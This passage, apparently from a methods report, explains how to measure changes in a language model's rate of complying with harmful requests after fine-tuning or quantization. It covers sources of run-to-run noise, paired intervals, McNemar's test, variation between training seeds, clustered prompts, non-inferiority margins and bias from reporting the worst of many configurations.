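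Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of additions changes from one request to the next. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The programs that multiply matrices may split up their sums differently for small and large batches, so the rounding in one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The server would return the same answers for exactly the same batch, but users can't control which other requests are batched with theirs.

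These rounding differences are usually harmless, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two outputs differed from that token on.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. On 500 other mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.0 point, about the same as for a Llama model that doesn't reason at length. Using 32-bit arithmetic reduced the standard deviation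 to 0.23 points or less for all four models on both tests. The researchers recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who relies on a single run at temperature zero. For testers with enough computing power, they instead recommend sampling several runs at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars.

Larsen ran harmful requests five times each at temperature zero. The wording varied for 26.6% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 82.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, but the safety label changed for only 5% and 9% respectively. This is probably because a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses, whereas the wording can diverge anywhere. In a small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), changing the batch size altered one Qwen3-8B answer only from the 58th token onwards.

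This noise is small for most safety deltas, and running both models on the same machine with the same batch size reduces it further. It matters more for studies that count flipped labels after quantization, because a few percent of labels can flip without any edit. These studies need a second run of the parent model, with a different batch size, to estimate how many flips to expect without an edit.

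### Do larger models vary as much?

Most of these measurements come from models with 1 to 13 billion weights, but many models in use are far larger. How well the findings apply to these larger models depends on the source of variation.

Noise from prompts and sampled answers depends on the number of prompts and each request's chance of success, not directly on the model's size. A large model that refuses almost everything will have a steadier ASR than a small one that refuses less consistently, but a small model with the same chances of success would be just as steady. Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion weights, so the flip rates may not hold for larger ones.

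Rounding differences affect large models too. Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights and received 80 different answers. Long reasoning may make this worse, because a small difference has more tokens in which to grow. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the length of answers varied between set-ups by thousands of tokens for the reasoning models and by at most a few hundred for the other models.

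Much less is known about training seeds. Chang and colleagues found that separate pretraining runs produced models with different weaknesses at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion weights, and they saw no sign that the effect disappears as models grow. All three sizes are very small by current standards. The only seed results here from a commercial model are for GPT-4o-mini, whose size is unpublished. An unconfirmed estimate puts it at about 8 billion weights, so it may not be large either.

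Variation between seeds could shrink or grow with model size. Larger models may need smaller changes to learn a new task, which would reduce the seed's effect. But they may also have more ways to fit the same examples, and these could affect refusal differently. The 9-point range from a 1-billion-weight Llama is therefore a poor estimate for a model a hundred times its size. Relying on a single training run implicitly treats the range as zero, which is also a poor estimate.

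## Putting an interval around the difference

A safety delta needs a margin of error. For one finished model, the margin only has to account for variation in the prompts and sampled answers, but for a training recipe it also has to account for variation between training runs. Researchers usually report the margin as a 95% interval, calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

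### One edited model and 440 prompts

Suppose a company gives 440 harmful requests to a chat model and to its fine-tuned version, with one answer per request. The judge's labels are:

| | Parent complies | Parent doesn't comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited model complies | 75 | 48 | 123 |
| Edited model doesn't comply | 13 | 304 | 317 |
| Total | 88 | 352 | 440 |

The ASR is 20.0% for the parent and 28.0% for the edited model, so the safety delta is 8.0 points. To find its standard error, the typical size of its error, give each prompt a score d. Let d be +1 if only the edited model complied, −1 if only the parent did, and 0 if the two models behaved alike. The delta is the average of d, and the average of d² is the share of prompts that flipped:

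delta = (48 − 13) / 440 = 0.0795

variance of d = (48 + 13) / 440 − 0.0795² = 0.1323

paired standard error = √(0.1323 / 440) = 0.0173

The standard error is 1.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the delta, from 4.6 to 11.4 points.

Someone who knew only the two ASRs would have to treat them as independent and add their variances:

unpaired standard error = √(0.280 × 0.720 / 440 + 0.200 × 0.800 / 440) = 0.0287

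That gives 2.9 points and an interval from 2.3 to 13.6, about two thirds wider than the paired one. Without pairing, the company would need about 1,200 prompts per model to match the precision it has with 440.

Pairing helps because some requests are more likely than others to be answered, whichever model receives them. If the prompt list happens to include many of these requests, both ASRs rise, and the shared part of the increase cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free" and recommends publishing the paired standard error together with the correlation between the two models' scores, which is 0.64 here. Pairing doesn't improve precision if the parent refuses every request, because its scores then don't vary.

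If the company samples K answers per prompt, it should average their scores for each model and calculate d from the two averages. Treating all 440 × K answers as independent would make the interval too narrow. Extra answers reduce only the sampling noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling 10 answers per question instead of 1 lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

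Miller advises against lowering the temperature for the same purpose. On a true-or-false test where the model's probability of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions. The total variance is no lower than with one sampled answer at the normal temperature, and the test measures the model at a setting that users may never see.

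These intervals also assume the judge's labels are correct. Correcting for judge errors means dividing by J, which widens the interval. Fiedler accounts for the extra uncertainty by resampling the human-labelled answers separately from the paired test prompts.

### McNemar's test

The psychologist and statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results like these in 1947. If the edit made no difference on average, each of the 61 flipped prompts would be equally likely to flip either way, like a coin toss. The test compares the two counts:

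(48 − 13)² / (48 + 13) = 20.1

If there were no real difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The test can also be done exactly, by calculating the probability of at least 48 heads in 61 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 4 in a million. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this exact one-sided version for detecting whether compression has damaged a model.

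The test does not use the 379 prompts on which the models agreed. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen model also gave 35 more harmful answers, but from more flips, 68 against 33. This lowers the statistic to 12.1, though chance would still produce such a gap less than once in 1,000 tests. For the 8-bit version, with 29 flips against 25, chance would produce a gap at least that large about two thirds of the time.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on 12,032 exam questions and dropped the 5,604 whose result never changed. The remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. This method is risky for safety tests because a cautious parent model refuses most harmful requests every time. The method would therefore discard most of the list, including requests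 that only the edited model would answer.

Readers can repeat the test if a study prints all four counts. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tests tool use in Polish, prints them for many of its comparisons. In one set of 67 tasks, its 8-bit and 4-bit models both succeeded on 26 and both failed on 29, the 8-bit model alone succeeded on 4, and the 4-bit model alone succeeded on 8. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, also ask for the two flip counts, but they couldn't run McNemar's test because they hadn't kept their own per-question results.

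### From one model to a training recipe

The interval from 4.6 to 11.4 describes one checkpoint. It estimates what would happen if the company gave the same two models a new list of similar prompts, not if it trained the model again.

Suppose the company does train four more models, changing only the seed, and tests them on the same 440 prompts. The five deltas are 8, 3, 12, 6 and 11 points. Two of them, 3 and 12, fall outside the first model's interval. The average is 8.0 and the standard deviation is

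s = √[(0² + 5² + 4² + 2² + 3²) / 4] = 3.67

The standard error of the average is 3.67 / √5 = 1.64 points. With only five runs, s is itself uncertain, so the multiplier comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom and is 2.776 instead of 1.96:

8.0 ± 2.776 × 1.64 = 3.4 to 12.6

This interval is for the recipe's average effect, and the next model could fall well outside it. A range for that model's measured delta is 8.0 ± 2.776 × 3.67 × √(1 + 1/5), or −3.2 to 19.2. A company that plans to train and deploy one more model should use this wider range or, better, test that model.

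Many papers report the average plus or minus one standard deviation. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) does this for a method of preserving safety during fine-tuning, tested with three seeds and 700 harmful prompts. Readers can easily mistake this range for a 95% interval for the average, which with three seeds extends about 2.5 standard deviations (4.303 / √3) to each side.

The parent is fixed in this example, but a control edit has its own seeds. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends training both versions with the same seed and analysing the difference for each seed. This removes the random variation that the two runs share. If the two datasets differ, the runs may share little variation even with the same seed, and pairing then has a small disadvantage. With five seeds for each version, a paired analysis has four degrees of freedom and an unpaired one has up to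 eight, for which the multiplier is only 2.306.

### Resampling seeds and prompts together

The seed interval still leaves something out, because all five models answered the same prompts. A measured delta for seed s can be written as

delta(s) = recipe's average effect + luck of training run s + luck of the prompt list + remaining noise

All five models are tested on the same 440 requests, so the choice of requests can shift all five deltas together. If fine-tuning happens to do unusual damage on these requests, all five deltas might be 2 points too high. Their spread would not change, so the error can't be detected from the spread alone.

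One remedy is a bootstrap, which imitates repeated studies by drawing new samples from the data. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, devised a version that resamples both seeds and test examples. For five fine-tuned models and one fixed parent, it works like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each seed and a column for each prompt, and enter d in every cell.
2. Draw five rows at random with replacement, so that some seeds may appear twice and others not at all.
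3. Draw 440 columns with replacement, using the same columns for every row.
4. Average the selected cells to get one simulated delta.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated deltas are the ends of the interval.

Sellam and colleagues used 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained with a different random seed, to compare two ways of reducing gender bias. They calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. When they resampled only the seeds, it was 0.005, which would have led a researcher to conclude that one method was clearly better. But it was 0.053 when they resampled only the test examples and 0.132 when they resampled both.

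With only a handful of seeds, the bootstrap gives too narrow an interval. Resampling five values understates their variance by a fifth and leaves out the t distribution's wider multiplier. For the five deltas here, resampling only the seeds gives an interval of roughly 5.1 to 10.9, compared with 3.4 to 12.6 using the t distribution.

*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors with three seeds, resamples only the test items and adds the seed variance by formula:

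standard error² = variance from resampling items + s² / number of seeds

Suppose resampling the prompts, with d averaged over the five models, gives a standard error of 1.5 points. The total standard error is then √(1.5² + 1.64²) = 2.2 points. Keeping the multiplier of 2.776 is the cautious choice and gives an interval from 1.8 to 14.2 points. A less cautious choice is to raise the degrees of freedom to about 13, since the prompt variance is well estimated. The interval then runs from 3.2 to 12.8 points.

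An interval that leaves out variation between seeds is acceptable if its label makes that clear. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) describes its intervals as conditional on the trained checkpoints and reports results for each seed separately.

### Zero harmful answers and small test sets

If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 requests, the usual standard error is √(0 × 1 / 100), which is zero. The interval then shrinks to a single point, as if the tester had proved that the model never complies. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate p could be and still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no harmful answers:

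(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 3.0%

A model that complies with 3% of harmful requests would still get a perfect score on a 100-prompt test about 1 time in 20. After a perfect score, the 95% upper limit on a model's compliance rate is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. The unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of AdvBench's 520 requests in 2023, so the upper limit on its compliance rate for similar requests is about 0.6%.

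The paired interval has the same problem when no prompt flips. One solution is a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting assumption. If the tester first assumes that all possible divisions among the four outcomes in the table are equally likely, 100 prompts without a flip give an interval from −2.9 to +2.9 points.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, on simulated test sets. They drew each model's true success rate uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time contained it 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap also did poorly on small sets. For a single rate, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still gives an interval with some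 width when the observed rate is zero. For the difference between two models on the same small set of questions, they recommend a Bayesian interval that takes the pairing into account.

Miller recommends the usual formula, so the two papers seem to disagree, but the choice of method matters only for small tests or rare events. For the 440 prompts here, the Bayesian interval with the same starting assumption runs from about 4.5 to 11.3 points, almost the same as before. Bowyer and colleagues argue that testers should use the safer methods anyway, because they take almost no extra effort and nobody can say in advance how many prompts are enough.

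### Prompts that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. But many safety tests contain groups of related prompts, such as the same request put into five jailbreak templates or ten rewordings of one question. If an edit makes a model answer one rewording, the model will probably answer others too.

With m prompts per group and a correlation ρ between the results within a group, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

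design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 440 prompts are 44 requests with 10 rewordings each, and the correlation between the values of d for rewordings of the same request is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, the standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.4 points, and the interval becomes 3.3 to 12.6 points.

The correlation is hard to guess. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it at 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template, but at about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. In the first case, 100 prompts in groups of ten give about as much information as 13 independent prompts, and in the second, about as much as 77.

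Qiu also measured how much a model's score on 100 mathematics problems varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

Testers can calculate a standard error that allows for groups by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

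clustered standard error = (1/N) × √[sum over groups of (sum of (d − delta) within the group)²]

Miller found that allowing for groups made the standard error of one reading test three times larger. But the method needs many groups, and so does resampling whole groups. In Qiu's tests, resampling produced intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Qiu had more success correcting with a correlation estimated from earlier results on other questions. Even that correction failed for a score that counts the best of 16 attempts, which is close to an at-least-one rate. With 10 templates, its intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time.

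A grouping calls for a correction only when the groups are a sample of those the conclusion covers. If a conclusion from SORRY-Bench is about exactly its 44 topics in equal shares, a new version of the test would cover the same topics, so differences between topics add no uncertainty. If the conclusion should extend to other topics, the correction applies. Qiu shows this with a mathematics test, where ordinary intervals were much too narrow when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied from draw to draw, but wide enough when the mix was fixed.

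### Differences and ratios near zero

In the 2023 experiment with Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from 1 harmful answer in 330 to 53. Treating the two rates as independent gives these approximate 95% intervals:

| Measure | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 15.8 points | 11.8 to 19.8 |
| Ratio | 53 | 7 to 380 |

Both intervals exclude no change, but the ratio is almost useless for measuring the size of the change because it depends so heavily on the parent model's single harmful answer.

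Differences can also mislead when parent models start from different rates. A rise of 2 points multiplies the risk by five for a parent at 0.5% but changes it little for a parent at 30%. Giving both rates along with the interval for the difference lets readers judge how much the change matters.

### Why "no significant change" doesn't mean safe

Suppose another company tests a quantized model and its parent on 100 prompts. Only the quantized model complies with 6 of them, and only the parent complies with 3. McNemar's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.51, and the company announces that quantization caused no significant loss of safety. The delta is +3 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +8.9, so the results are compatible with no change and also with a rise in compliance of almost 9 points.

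A small enough test will find no significant change in almost any model. Zhuang and colleagues give a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(share of prompts that flip / number of prompts)

If 10% of prompts flip, this is 8.9 points with 100 prompts and 4.0 with 500.

Claims that an edit did no harm often lack adequate evidence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a preset limit on how large a difference would count as negligible. The paper also reanalysed 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. About 70% of those from volunteers and 78% of those from one company showed neither a significant difference nor convincing evidence that the difference was below 2 points.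 These comparisons tested ability, but the same reasoning applies to refusals.

### Ruling out a rise

To show that an edit preserved safety, a tester can use a non-inferiority test. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest rise in ASR that would be acceptable, and then tries to rule out anything larger. The edited model passes if

delta + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a rise matters. If the true rise equals the margin, the model has a 5% chance of passing by luck.

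The number of prompts follows from the chance of passing when the edit really did no harm. When the true delta is zero, the standard error is about √(share flipped / N). For an 80% chance of passing, the margin has to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, so

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share flipped / margin²

If 5% of prompts flip and the margin is 2 points, N = 6.18 × 0.05 / 0.02², or about 770 prompts. Other cases differ widely:

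| Share of prompts that flip | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,240 | 310 | 140 |
| 5% | 3,090 | 770 | 340 |
| 10% | 6,180 | 1,550 | 690 |
| 14% | 8,660 | 2,160 | 960 |

AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench each have between 440 and 520 requests, so none is large enough by itself for a 2-point margin when 5% of prompts flip. Kübler and colleagues reran a Llama model on ability tests with different software or hardware, and 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong. At those rates, even an unedited model would need about 200 to 430 prompts to pass with a 2-point margin.

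The table assumes a true delta of zero. If the edit raises the true ASR by 1 point, only 1 point separates the true delta from the 2-point margin, and the tester needs about 3,100 prompts instead of 770.

Singh uses the same formula for equivalence tests, which are meant to rule out a fall as well as a rise. The formula gives too few prompts for these tests because the result has to stay within two limits instead of one. With 770 prompts, an unchanged model would pass only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 1,070 prompts. The one-sided test is enough to support a claim that safety did not get worse.

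The margin is a judgment about acceptable harm, so the tester should set it before seeing the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests models inside software that guides them through tasks, set it at 2 points, as the smallest difference that might affect a decision to deploy. One kind of software had a statistically significant effect that was also reliably smaller than 2 points. This can happen because a large test can detect effects too small to matter.

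A tester who can't justify a particular margin can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of measurement. For the quantized model with 6 flips against 3, that margin is 3 + 1.645 × 2.98, or 7.9 points. The tester can then write "We can rule out a rise of more than 7.9 points", which is far more informative and far less reassuring than "no significant change".

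Even in a large test, the usual standard error fails here too when it reaches zero. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) reports 27 equivalence tests on a method for speeding up text generation. Two failed although the measured difference was exactly zero, because both versions had scored at the top of the scale. However large the test, a limit on the average also doesn't limit how much worse a model can do on particular prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore train models under a rule that restricts the share of safety examples that get worse by more than a set amount.

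### The worst of 40

Researchers often try many configurations and report the most harmful one, as TamperBench does with 40 settings for each kind of fine-tuning. The highest measured ASR tends to overestimate the chosen model's true ASR, because a configuration may rank first partly because random variation in the test raised its score.

Suppose that several versions of a model all have a true ASR of 20%, and that a tester measures each one on its own 440 prompts. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 440), or 1.9 points. On average, the highest result exceeds the true value by these amounts:

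| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess in points | Highest measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 22.9% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 24.1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 24.8% |

A tester who took the highest result from 40 versions and subtracted the parent's true rate of 20% would report, on average, a safety loss of 4.1 points that doesn't exist. Putting an ordinary 95% interval around that result doesn't solve the problem, because in about 64% of such searches the whole interval would lie above 20%.

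The bias is smaller when all the versions answer the same prompts, because they then share some of the luck. If their errors had a correlation of 0.64, like the two models at the start of this section, the excess would fall from 2.2 to 1.3 standard errors. The bias also shrinks when one configuration is truly much worse than the rest. A developer who tries many training settings and reports the safest result will tend to make the model look safer than it is, for the same reason.

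The tester can fix this by using the first test only to choose a configuration, then measuring that configuration again on new prompts. This requires one extra test, since the other 39 configurations don't need to be retested. If no more prompts are available, the tester can split the 440 in half before the search, choose on one half and measure on the other, but this raises the standard error of the final measurement from 1.9 to 2.7 points. Sampling new answers to the old prompts is not enough, because the chosen configuration may do unusually well on those particular prompts.

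Whether to retrain the model as well depends on the claim. An attacker can keep the most harmful checkpoint from a search, so a study of the worst case should test that same checkpoint on new prompts. A researcher who says a certain learning rate is dangerous should also train new models with that rate, since the search may have picked a random seed that gave unusually harmful results.

When a fresh test is impossible, a tester can still check whether the worst result is worse than chance would produce. Kübler and colleagues do this for a model tested on several tasks. They find the task with the most lopsided flips, then simulate thousands of sets of results in which each flip is equally likely to go either way, and record how lopsided the most lopsided task is in each set. The p-value is the share of simulations at least as extreme as the real result. The same method works for 40 configurations,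 though it is somewhat too cautious if the configurations share prompts, because the simulation treats them as independent. The method doesn't correct the size of the delta, which will still be too large on average.
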